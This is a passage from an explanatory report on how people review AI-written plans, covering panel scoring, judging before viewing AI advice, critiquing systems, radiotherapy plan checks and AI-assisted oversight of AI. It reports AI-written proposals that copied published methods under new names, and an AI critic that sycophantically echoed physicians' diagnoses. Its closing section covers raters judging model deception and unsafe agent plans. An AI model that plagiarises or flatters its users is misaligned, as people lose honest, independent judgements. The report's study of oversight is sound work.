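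### Looking for copied ideas

A reviewer may also have the relevant knowledge and not use it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 specialists in language technology to assume that AI-written research documents had copied earlier work, and to look for the source. The specialists found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step or borrowed heavily from a few, and the earlier papers' authors agreed. The count rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases where those authors couldn't be reached.

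One of these documents was a sample proposal from the 2024 study of research ideas. It renamed a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph" but otherwise followed a published method step by step. That study's expert reviewers hadn't identified the copying. Gupta and Pruthi suggest they missed it because they were rating novelty and feasibility, not searching for sources.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't a clean test of it, because the two groups were different people and the specialists looking for copies knew that an AI had written every document. Telling people to presume copying can also make them see it where it isn't. In four cases, researchers who had written the supposed source lowered the specialists' similarity score by at least two points out of five. Gupta and Pruthi included no human-written proposals, so they can't say whether people's proposals borrow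 less.

### How often do experts agree?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much ten AI safety researchers agreed about 135 short research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. To check whether a preference was shared beyond one pair, Baig and colleagues compared it with the other two researchers' scores.

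Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for revised judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, at 68%. Strongly confident judgements had agreed 59% of the time before discussion, but each figure comes from only about 60 or 70 comparisons, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

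The researchers' best-known figure comes from a selected set of 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Because one expert had already seen a large difference in each of these pairs, the same rate should not be expected for a typical pair. The figure also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the proposals.

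Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, so about a quarter of the disagreements concerned something that one reviewer could have shown the other. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, practicality and novelty. More time might have prevented some of the disagreements. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *TASTE*, pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The published schedule works out at six minutes alone and four in discussion.

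### Senior physicists outside their specialty

Many committees consist of people who know the general field but not the specific topic they are reviewing. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested a panel like this. For each of eight topics, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on it wrote a one-page project plan, and three AI models each wrote a plan for the same project. Four senior physicists, who were not necessarily specialists in those topics, rated all 32 plans without knowing who had written them.

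The AI plans averaged 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52, but the physicists often disagreed with one another, and they preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. In one of the other three, the human plan was unusually thin and scored only 2.4.

Averaging across criteria hides differences too. Plans from the AI model DeepSeek had the highest overall score, 3.74. They scored nearly half a point higher than the human plans on clarity and on listing resources and tools, but slightly lower on whether the methods suited the goal and whether the timeline was realistic. A funder who cared mainly about whether a project would work would have had no reason to prefer them.

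When the physicists guessed that an AI had written a plan, their reasons included unrealistic timelines and irrelevant or nonsensical methods. If they were right about these problems, the plans had substantive errors that a committee would not learn about from the average scores alone.

Liu and colleagues did not have a panel of specialists rate the same plans, so their results can't show what the non-specialists missed. None of the studies in this section compares specialists with non-specialists on the same lesson, treatment or emergency plan. The closest evidence from teaching is the biology mistake that the *EduPanel* experts accepted.

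### How to combine the scores of a mixed panel

Suppose the four people from the vaccination example rate two plans from 1 to 5. Plan A is well presented, and its only error concerns the freezer. Plan B has no serious error but is clumsy and hard to follow.

| Reviewer | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 4 |
| Clinic manager | 5 | 3 |
| Caretaker | 5 | 4 |
| Regular user of the assistant | 4 | 3 |
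| Average | 3.75 | 3.5 |

The plan that would ruin every dose has the higher average score. Its lead is even larger when the scores are compared by median, a common way to limit the influence of one odd score, at 4.5 to 3.5. Both methods count the nurse's 1 as one opinion among four, although it is the only score from somebody who knows how to store vaccines.

Counting objections has a similar weakness. Suppose each of four reviewers objects to 10% of sound plans. When a plan has an error that only one of them is qualified to see, that reviewer objects 60% of the time and the other three still object 10% of the time. If they decide independently, the results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to reject a plan.

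| Objections needed | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 34% |
| Two | 17% | 5% |
| Three | 2% | 0.4% |

Requiring three objections out of four would make the specialist almost useless, while letting any one person reject a plan would block a third of the sound ones. A better rule may be for one objection to pause the plan until somebody has checked the stated reason. If the checks were always right, the panel would stop the 60% of flawed plans in which the specialist had named the fault. It would reject no sound plans, although it would have to check objections to 34% of them. The check is often easy, such as reading the storage instructions on a box of vaccines.

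The results from *TASTE* give some support to having reviewers discuss their judgments instead of averaging their scores. Averaging a confident researcher's score with a partner's produced 57% agreement with outsiders, no better than the 59% for the researcher's score alone. Discussion at least gives reviewers a chance to discover that they have misread something.

Giving more weight to confident reviewers is risky on a mixed panel, because the most confident person may be the one who trusts the tool most. Among the AI safety researchers, who all worked in the field they were judging, higher confidence went with better agreement. Ma and colleagues' participants had very different backgrounds, and those who trusted AI more were also more confident in their finished work, but that work was not graded higher.

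Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. The caretaker and the manager both gave Plan A a 5, but neither knew how to store vaccines, and both may have been responding to the same neat layout. If so, their two scores should count as one piece of evidence, and only about presentation. Something similar may have happened when Liu and colleagues had two AI models rate the physics plans. The models gave similar scores, and both rated the AI-written plans almost a point above the human ones, with nearly full marks for clarity. The physicists saw no such difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' agreement to a shared preference for AI-style writing, and a human panel could also share a preference.

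An organisation can guard against this by asking reviewers to mark which parts of a plan they could judge and to give reasons for their judgement of each part, instead of one score for the whole plan. If nobody on the vaccination panel knew the hall, the review would then show that nobody had assessed the booking, even if the rest of the plan was rated highly.

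## What can a single reviewer do to catch more errors?

Only one person reviews most plans, so catching errors depends entirely on that person's knowledge and attention. Researchers have tested several procedures that might help a lone reviewer. The best-supported is to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, although the evidence comes from short cases and multiple-choice questions. Asking about a plan's assumptions has weaker support, and using a checklist has very little.

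### Judging before looking

A reviewer who writes down their own view of the job before reading a plan has something to compare the plan with. Otherwise, a finished plan can shape their idea of the job before they have formed their own. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning* describes this risk for trainee teachers, who may take both the solution and the criteria for judging it from a complete AI-written lesson plan.

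Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, randomly assigned to three groups of 80. For each of 12 short classroom situations, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One group answered, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation before answering and could then reconsider. The third worked without AI.

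Half of the recommendations were misleading, though professionally worded. In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke up in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on pupils at random.

The table covers the two groups with AI, after Yan excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed.

| Final answer | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
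|---|---|---|
| Right, when the advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right, when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.91 times as high for people who judged before seeing it as for people who saw it first (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). Those who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. Judging first therefore seems to have protected what participants already knew without adding to it. The protection was incomplete, since they still changed a right answer to a wrong one in about one in ten of their judgements under misleading advice.

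Extra time doesn't explain the benefit, because the group that saw the advice first spent somewhat longer on the task. People who judged first also committed themselves to an answer, and only the group that saw the advice first received a prompt to reread the situation. Yan's results don't show which of these differences, including the order itself, mattered.

People who judge first may cling to their own answer when the AI has a better one. Yan found no significant loss when the advice was good, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The confidence interval, applied to the 66.2% in the table, runs from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 3.

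Even a small loss of accuracy on good advice would matter where bad advice is rare. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were misleading and the percentages in the table held, judging first would produce about 8 more right answers on those 50 and 9 or 10 fewer on the other 950, leaving overall accuracy about the same. The procedure would still be worthwhile if acting on bad advice does more harm than passing over good advice, as it often does with plans.

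Yan's participants only had to pick from a list, whereas a plan reviewer has to form a view from scratch. Writing a complete rival plan would use up the time the AI saved, so a practical compromise is to write a few lines listing the essential steps, quantities and dates. The pilots who sketched their own routes did far more than that, and it remains untested whether a short list gives the same protection.

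### When the AI is usually right

A trial with doctors found no advantage in making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The rest answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, and then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

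Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those who judged first averaged 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 against it). The group that saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

The two experiments can be reconciled because they differed in how much bad advice people received. Yan made half of the advice misleading, whereas Everett and colleagues planted no errors. Their AI alone averaged 87%, compared with 75% for the physicians before they saw its analysis. Judging first protects people from bad advice, and these physicians received little of it. The trial is good evidence about working with an AI that usually outperforms its user, but it provides little evidence about whether that user would catch a serious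 mistake.

It also gives an idea of how much time judging first adds. Physicians who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra minute or so is a modest addition to a ten-minute case, but a plan would probably need more because the reviewer has more to write.

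### Making people stop and think

Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes reviewers think about a specific question before continuing. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI assistants existed. In a "diagnostic time-out", for example, a doctor pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. People seldom take these steps unprompted. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Louise David and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

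Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on decisions made with AI. The 199 online participants included in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw each suggestion with an explanation. Others had a forcing step, in which they had to either decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it.

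When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing step chose its wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw only the suggestion and explanation. The share who identified the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people who answered the same questions without AI got 49% right, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. No forcing step was significantly better than another, so it is unclear whether deciding first works better than being made to wait.

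Across all the questions, accuracy in choosing the ingredient was almost the same with both kinds of AI help, 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since forcing helped so much when the AI's suggestion was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the suggestion was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on the right suggestions was roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without. Yan looked for this same trade-off and couldn't rule it out.

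The step also helped some people more than others. Among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking, the share of completely right answers when the AI's suggestion was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got better at choosing which ingredient to replace, but a manager shouldn't expect the step to help every reviewer equally.

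### Questions about a plan's assumptions

Ghosh and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on forcing steps for AI-written plans. Their 214 online participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained one planted fault each: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their group's forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the fault.

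One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

People who answered questions about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the main results don't establish that questions about assumptions are better than no questions.

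In the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues report a statistical model of accuracy that accounted for the task and for participants' attitudes and experience. They describe its results as consistent with the main ones, but the order of the groups is exactly reversed.

| Group | Rank for accuracy in the main results | Accuracy in the adjusted model | Accuracy if the model's coding is backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
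| Questions about assumptions | Highest | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds of question | Second | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | Third | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" questions | Lowest | 58% | 42% |

A likely explanation is that the model had right and wrong answers swapped. The last column shows the figures with the swap corrected, and their order matches the main results. The swap would also explain why participants were more accurate on the tasks with planted faults in the model but less accurate on them in the main results.

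This is an inference, and Ghosh and colleagues don't mention such a mistake. Questions about assumptions may have helped considerably if the inference is right, but otherwise they made people less accurate than having no questions did. Reversed coding can't explain why the appendix gives two very different p-values, 0.002 and 0.33, for the comparison between the assumptions group and the control group. Until somebody reanalyses the data, the experiment is a weak basis for requiring these questions.

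Another reason for caution is that participants could choose from a list of possible assumptions GPT-4o had written for each step, or write their own. A reviewer with an ordinary plan has no such list and has to come up with the assumptions, which is probably the hard part.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. Five began with the draft and paid less attention to the plan. The questions made them look at steps they had skipped, and participants often went back to the source material while answering. One noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that the task hadn't supplied. Automation bias tends to cut short this return to the source, so the questions are worth trying even though the numbers don't yet prove that they work. They are most useful when the reviewer then checks the answer, for example by reading the lease after identifying the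 assumption that it allows cooking.

### Imagining failure and using checklists

Some planners hold a premortem, in which they imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The "what if" questions are the closest test of this among the experiments on AI-written plans. In the main results, people who answered these questions did worst, although not significantly worse than people who answered no questions. Some interviewees also found the questions tiring or said they interrupted their thinking.

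The "what if" questions differ from a premortem, though, because they concerned a single step that participants had chosen themselves. Participants could easily miss a fault elsewhere in the plan. Many also used the question to recheck the plan's logic and didn't trace what a failure would lead to. In a premortem, the reviewer assumes that the plan has failed and can look anywhere for the cause, including steps missing from the plan. That might work better, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

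There is even less evidence on checklists. None of the experiments described so far compared reviewers of AI-written plans who had a checklist with reviewers who didn't. A checklist could help because people often miss what isn't in front of them, as the car mechanics did with the incomplete list of causes, and a checklist puts some of it in front of them. FEMA's questions about who does each task, when and with what would work well, because a reviewer has to look for names, dates and quantities to answer them.

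A checklist can also falsely reassure a reviewer, as the automatic checks did for one of the programmers. After completing it, the reviewer may stop looking for problems it doesn't cover.

### Warnings and confidence signals

Parasuraman and Manzey's review and the study of teaching videos both suggest that the easiest precaution, telling reviewers that the AI may be wrong, isn't enough.

A warning might work better if it came at the moment of decision. The nudge trial with 72 physicians tested this approach on diagnoses, but even a clear benefit there would not show how to design a nudge for a plan. A general message beside a 20-step plan gives the reviewer no reason to examine one step more closely than another.

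A confidence signal could supply that reason by marking the steps where the AI's confidence is lowest. Everett and colleagues hope that future systems will share well-calibrated confidence, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports the idea, since people judged a model's answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

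The risk is that a reviewer will overlook flaws in the unmarked steps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, two of them flawed, and the signal marks 80% of flawed steps and 10% of sound ones. On average, it would mark 3.4 steps, 1.6 of them flawed. A reviewer who checked only the marked steps would save a great deal of work but miss one flawed step in five, however carefully they checked. This effect can be strong, and the British breast-screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

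Reviewers can't rely on their own confidence to tell when they are wrong. Yan's participants rated their confidence at about 77 out of 100 when they were right, and still at 63 to 65 when they were wrong after misleading advice.

### Letting the machine criticise a person's plan

A reviewer can also reverse the roles by making the plan and having the machine look for faults in it. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, described such programs, called critiquing systems, in a 2003 report. They take a problem and a person's partial or finished solution, and return a critique. DRDC considers them well suited to open-ended work because they can be useful with limited knowledge. For example, a program that has only the rules for storing vaccines couldn't plan a clinic, but it could flag a plan to freeze a vaccine that should only be refrigerated.

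Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system on medical technologists, laboratory staff who identify the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. One group solved four cases with the system's criticism, and another solved them without computer support. The group with the system made fewer misdiagnoses, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000005).

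This is strong evidence that criticism can help professionals, but the study compared it with no help at all, so it doesn't show that criticism is better than a proposal. To test that, researchers would need to have the same program propose answers to one group and criticize the answers of another, and include cases the program gets wrong. Philip Smith, who worked on this study, also worked on the flight-planning experiments, where a brittle program's proposal led some pilots to a poor route. A brittle program should do less damage as a critic, because the person has already worked through the problem, but it could still miss a bad plan or lead them to abandon a good one.

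Language models can now criticise almost any plan, not only those in a narrow specialty. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians gave their diagnoses first, and the AI then compared these with its own and commented on each. These physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The improvement can't be credited to the criticism alone, because the physicians also saw the AI's answers and may have benefited from taking a second look.

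In the same trial, the AI critic was more likely to list the physician's diagnoses if it had seen them first, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them first, compared with 3% where it hadn't. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. This makes the critic least useful when the reviewer is wrong, so a reviewer who wants an independent plan should ask for it before showing the AI any notes, and ask for criticism in a separate conversation.

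Having a person write the whole plan gives up most of the speed that made AI attractive. As a compromise, the AI can criticise the short list that the reviewer wrote before looking at the AI's plan. Whether a second AI should criticise the first one's plan is a separate question, because no person would have thought the problem through beforehand.

### Correcting the error and reviewing again

A reviewer who finds an error can reject the plan without explanation or say exactly what is wrong. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, compared the two in medicine. They presented 300 patients' cases to AI systems in stages, releasing test results in the order doctors could have known them. At each stage, the AI had to choose tests and treatments. They stopped the AI at its first serious error, then had it continue from that point with different kinds of feedback.

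In one version, the feedback was only that the decision was not accepted and should be reconsidered. In another, it gave the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. People with clinical backgrounds then rated what the AI did next in 150 of these cases, without being told which feedback it had received.

| What happened next | Bare rejection | Specific correction |
|---|---|---|
| The original error was resolved | 24.8% | 73.6% |
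| It was resolved and the next decision was defensible, with no serious risk | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated hazard appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Specific corrections worked about equally well whether they were written as structured notes or ordinary prose. Their advantage over a bare rejection is unsurprising, because a bare rejection doesn't identify the error. The rise in new hazards is more troubling. In 21.4% of cases, the AI fixed the original error after a specific correction but then created a new hazard. Only 39.6% of cases ended with the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new hazard over the two stages.

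The corrections were rarely at fault. The researchers suspect that the AI kept applying a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Among the new hazards, claims that the current evidence did not support were more common after a specific correction (21%) than after a bare rejection (13%). An AI that changes more of its decisions may also have more chances to make mistakes.

In a pilot, ten raters assessed the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether the potential harm was serious (Fleiss' kappa 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the main results, three people rated each decision and a senior physician settled the widest disagreements. The difference in resolved errors is large enough that it should hold despite some disagreement between raters, but the difference in new hazards is less certain, with a 95% confidence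 interval of 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points.

The steps of a plan depend on one another, so correcting one can make another wrong. After any substantial correction, the reviewer should read the whole revised plan, not just the corrected line.

The reviewer's correction also has to be right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. When a physician objected, the AI agreed at once and explained why the distinction mattered. The objection was correct, but a system that tends to agree with its users might accept a mistaken one just as readily.

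### One plan in forty minutes

Suppose a primary school asks an AI assistant to plan a trip to a castle for 48 pupils and six adults on a Tuesday in June. Under the proposed plan, the school will collect consent forms by the first of the month and book a 53-seat coach for 9:00. The group will arrive at 10:30 and immediately start a guided tour, then have a picnic in the grounds at 12:30. It will leave at 14:00 and reach the school at 15:30, when parents collect their children. The plan ends with a warning that AI can make mistakes.

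The example is invented, the times are guesses, and the plan contains something for nearly every step to find. Real plans are less obliging.

| What the teacher does | Error exposed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the essentials before opening the plan, then compares the two | Nobody brings the pupils' inhalers and other medicines | 9 |
| Asks what the plan assumes, and phones the castle | There are no guided tours on Tuesdays | 8 |
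| Asks FEMA's questions about each step | The coach has 53 seats for 54 people | 5 |
| Imagines that the trip went badly | If the coach is late, nobody has a way to tell the parents | 3 |
| Has the AI criticise the teacher's own list in a new conversation | There is nowhere indoors to eat if it rains | 4 |
| Phones the coach company and sends the AI specific corrections | None | 6 |
| Reads the whole revised plan | The group will now arrive after the tour has started | 5 |

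The last error appears when the assistant corrects the plan. The coach company has a 57-seat coach on Wednesday, but not until 9:30. When the teacher tells the assistant this, it changes the day, the coach and the departure time but leaves the tour at 10:30. The drive takes an hour and a half, so the group would arrive at 11:00. A teacher who checks only that the new coach has enough seats would approve the plan.

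Rejecting the plan without explanation would have helped little, because the assistant had no way to check when the castle runs its tours. The warning at the bottom took no effort and didn't reveal any errors. Phoning the castle was one of the more laborious steps, but rereading the plan could not have replaced it.

The whole review takes 40 minutes, whereas reading the plan once and approving it might take four. The reviewer with six hours a day could fully review only nine of the twelve plans that arrive. They could ask for fewer plans, or keep the full procedure for those whose failure would hurt somebody. For the others, they could do just the first two steps, which take 17 minutes and would have caught both the missing medicines and the wrong day.

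## Does a second reader, human or machine, catch what the first one missed?

If the teacher gives the finished trip plan to a colleague for a second signature, the signature is useful only if the colleague catches errors the teacher missed. Even a colleague with a good catch rate may miss the same errors. Suppose a batch of plans has 100 errors and two readers each catch 50. If their misses are unrelated, the second reader finds half of what the first missed, and together they catch 75. If the second reader finds only a fifth of what the first missed, they catch 60.

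| Who catches the error | Unrelated misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers | 25 | 40 |
| Only the first | 25 | 10 |
| Only the second | 25 | 10 |
| Neither | 25 | 40 |

An office that tracked each reader's catch rate would see 50% in every case, so it couldn't tell which column described its own reviews.

### Why two readers miss the same errors

People with the same training tend to have the same gaps, which is one reason to use panels with mixed qualifications. Two people who read only the plan will both miss an error that only the lease would reveal. A reader who knows that a colleague has already approved the plan may also try less hard, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka recounts an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

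Two readers can miss the same errors even when neither influences the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a software engineering study that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Programmers independently developed 27 versions of a program, and each version went through a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

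A likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose any reader has a 90% chance of catching each of the easy errors, which make up half the errors in a plan, and a 10% chance of catching each of the hard ones, which make up the other half. Every reader then catches 50% on average. Two readers working independently will catch 99% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% in all. The second reader finds only 18% of what the first one missed, even though neither reader has slacked off or deferred to the other. Real errors can differ this much in difficulty, as the programmers' silent defects did.

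### Two people in a cockpit

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. The experiment used the simplified flying task in which an automated aid fails to announce six events and gives six wrong instructions. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

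The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people missed events independently at that rate, a pair would miss only about 0.6 of the six. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one. The multiplication problems gave the second student a reason to look away, so the result applies more to a busy colleague than to one whose only job is to check.

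Crews taught what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. The training didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Telling crews they must verify every instruction made no significant difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction.

NASA ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, and according to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem there too. All the pilots flew in pairs, so the experiment can't show whether having a second pilot made any difference.

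### Which errors physicists catch in radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy plan sets out where a machine will aim radiation and how much it will deliver. Hospitals routinely have a medical physicist review the plan before the patient's first session. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, measured how well this review works. They chose 17 errors with high frequency and severity scores from incident records and put them into six mock patient charts. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they normally would, and at least six read each chart.

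The physicists caught the errors 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%), a higher rate than in most of the studies of AI-written text. But the rate depended heavily on the error.

| Error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong aiming point in a reference image | 93% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescribed dose | 92% |
| Invalid quality test | 85% |
| Wrong aiming point in the planning system | 38% |
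| Plan built on the wrong CT scan | 0% |

A second physicist would add little for the errors at either end of this table. Two independent readers would catch more than 99% of the dose errors, but one already catches nearly all of them. The confidence interval for detecting the wrong scan runs from 0% to 39%, which is consistent with six physicists all missing it. If hardly any physicist notices a wrong scan, a second one who works in the same way won't either. A reader can check the dose against the prescription, but a plan built on the wrong scan may look consistent.

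Combining different kinds of check seems to work better than repeating one. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Ford and colleagues in which the physicist's review detected 63% of errors. Adding other checks, including a doctor's review, radiation measurements and a review by the therapists who run the machine, raised this to 97%. That implies the other checks caught about 92% of the errors the physicist missed.

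Such figures may describe what the checks could achieve at their best, and actual reviews can fall well short of that. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (2020) puts the physicist's check at only 60% "even assuming perfect performance". In a blinded study by Talcott and colleagues, staff who went over plans together at weekly chart rounds found 55% of the simulated errors (cited in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*).

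### Reviewing plans that software has made

Nealon and colleagues also compared reviews done with and without a checklist, which the research on AI-written text has not done. Their plans came from software that automatically outlines a patient's organs and works out the treatment. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 planted errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one. They all used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain.

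In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned trainees to use a shorter checklist or none. The six who finished with the checklist found 70% of the errors, and the eight who finished without it found 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Some trainees in the checklist group also dropped out. The result probably overstates how much checklists help in general, because the researchers based both the checklist and the planted errors on the same analysis of how the software was likely to fail. A checklist will help less with plans that fail in ways nobody has foreseen.

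In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicists would notice a wrong input to automatic planning software. Five physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated plans for prostate cancer. For four of the plans, the researchers had requested a 3 mm margin around the target instead of the standard 4 to 6 mm, so the software produced plans that met their dose goals for the wrong target.

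Two of the physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans with correct margins. Margins are hard to check by eye. Two of these three measured a three-dimensional shape by hand, and the third redrew the margins in a program that draws them slightly differently. Neither labels that described a margin as non-standard nor the physicists' years of experience made a difference.

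If a clinic picked two of these five physicists at random, it would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the two who ignored margins, and they would catch none of the errors. Any other pair would catch every wrong margin but also object to a large share of the right ones. The second reader would look excellent if the clinic counted only the errors caught, but staff who kept investigating groundless objections might well stop taking them seriously.

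Software can handle routine comparisons more reliably than people can. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program that checks more than fifty items in about ten seconds, mostly by comparing the treatment plan with the hospital's records. It found errors in about 37% of 159 plans that physicists had already checked. The most common error was a mismatch between the imaging a doctor had prescribed and the imaging scheduled. Most of the errors in a separate batch that physicists had not yet seen were of low severity, so the 37% should not be read as the share of patients in danger.

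People still have to check some items themselves, including whether the plan uses the correct scan and whether it reflects the doctor's intention. The wrong scan is the error that none of the physicists in Gopan and colleagues' study caught. Adding the program to their review would probably have exposed many small mismatches, but not the wrong scan.

### When an AI helps people check an AI

A language model can read the parts of a plan that such a program can't, and its mistakes differ somewhat from people's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an AI agent's actions were unsafe. They used the most common answer from three raters as the human answer.

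Without help, these groups of raters were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

A second AI was a less useful partner than a person. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The correlation between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60. Asking a second AI to criticise the first one's plan may still expose some errors, but these results suggest that a person would add more, at least when the person and the model are about equally accurate.

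The advantage shrank when the AI helped people answer. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 typical questions.

| | Unaided raters right | Raters with Sonnet's answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| 653 questions that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
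| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

Raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 62.5% to 61.7% overall. Showing raters a list of several Sonnet answers didn't solve the problem. In one set of questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one.

In a different version, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

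On the questions about plans for an AI agent, unaided raters missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for raters who saw Sonnet's answers and 15.1% for those with Gemini's smaller questions. Raters with help did better on the safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause. The raters weren't specialists, and experts might keep more of their own corrections. Judging first might help too, but the researchers didn't test it.

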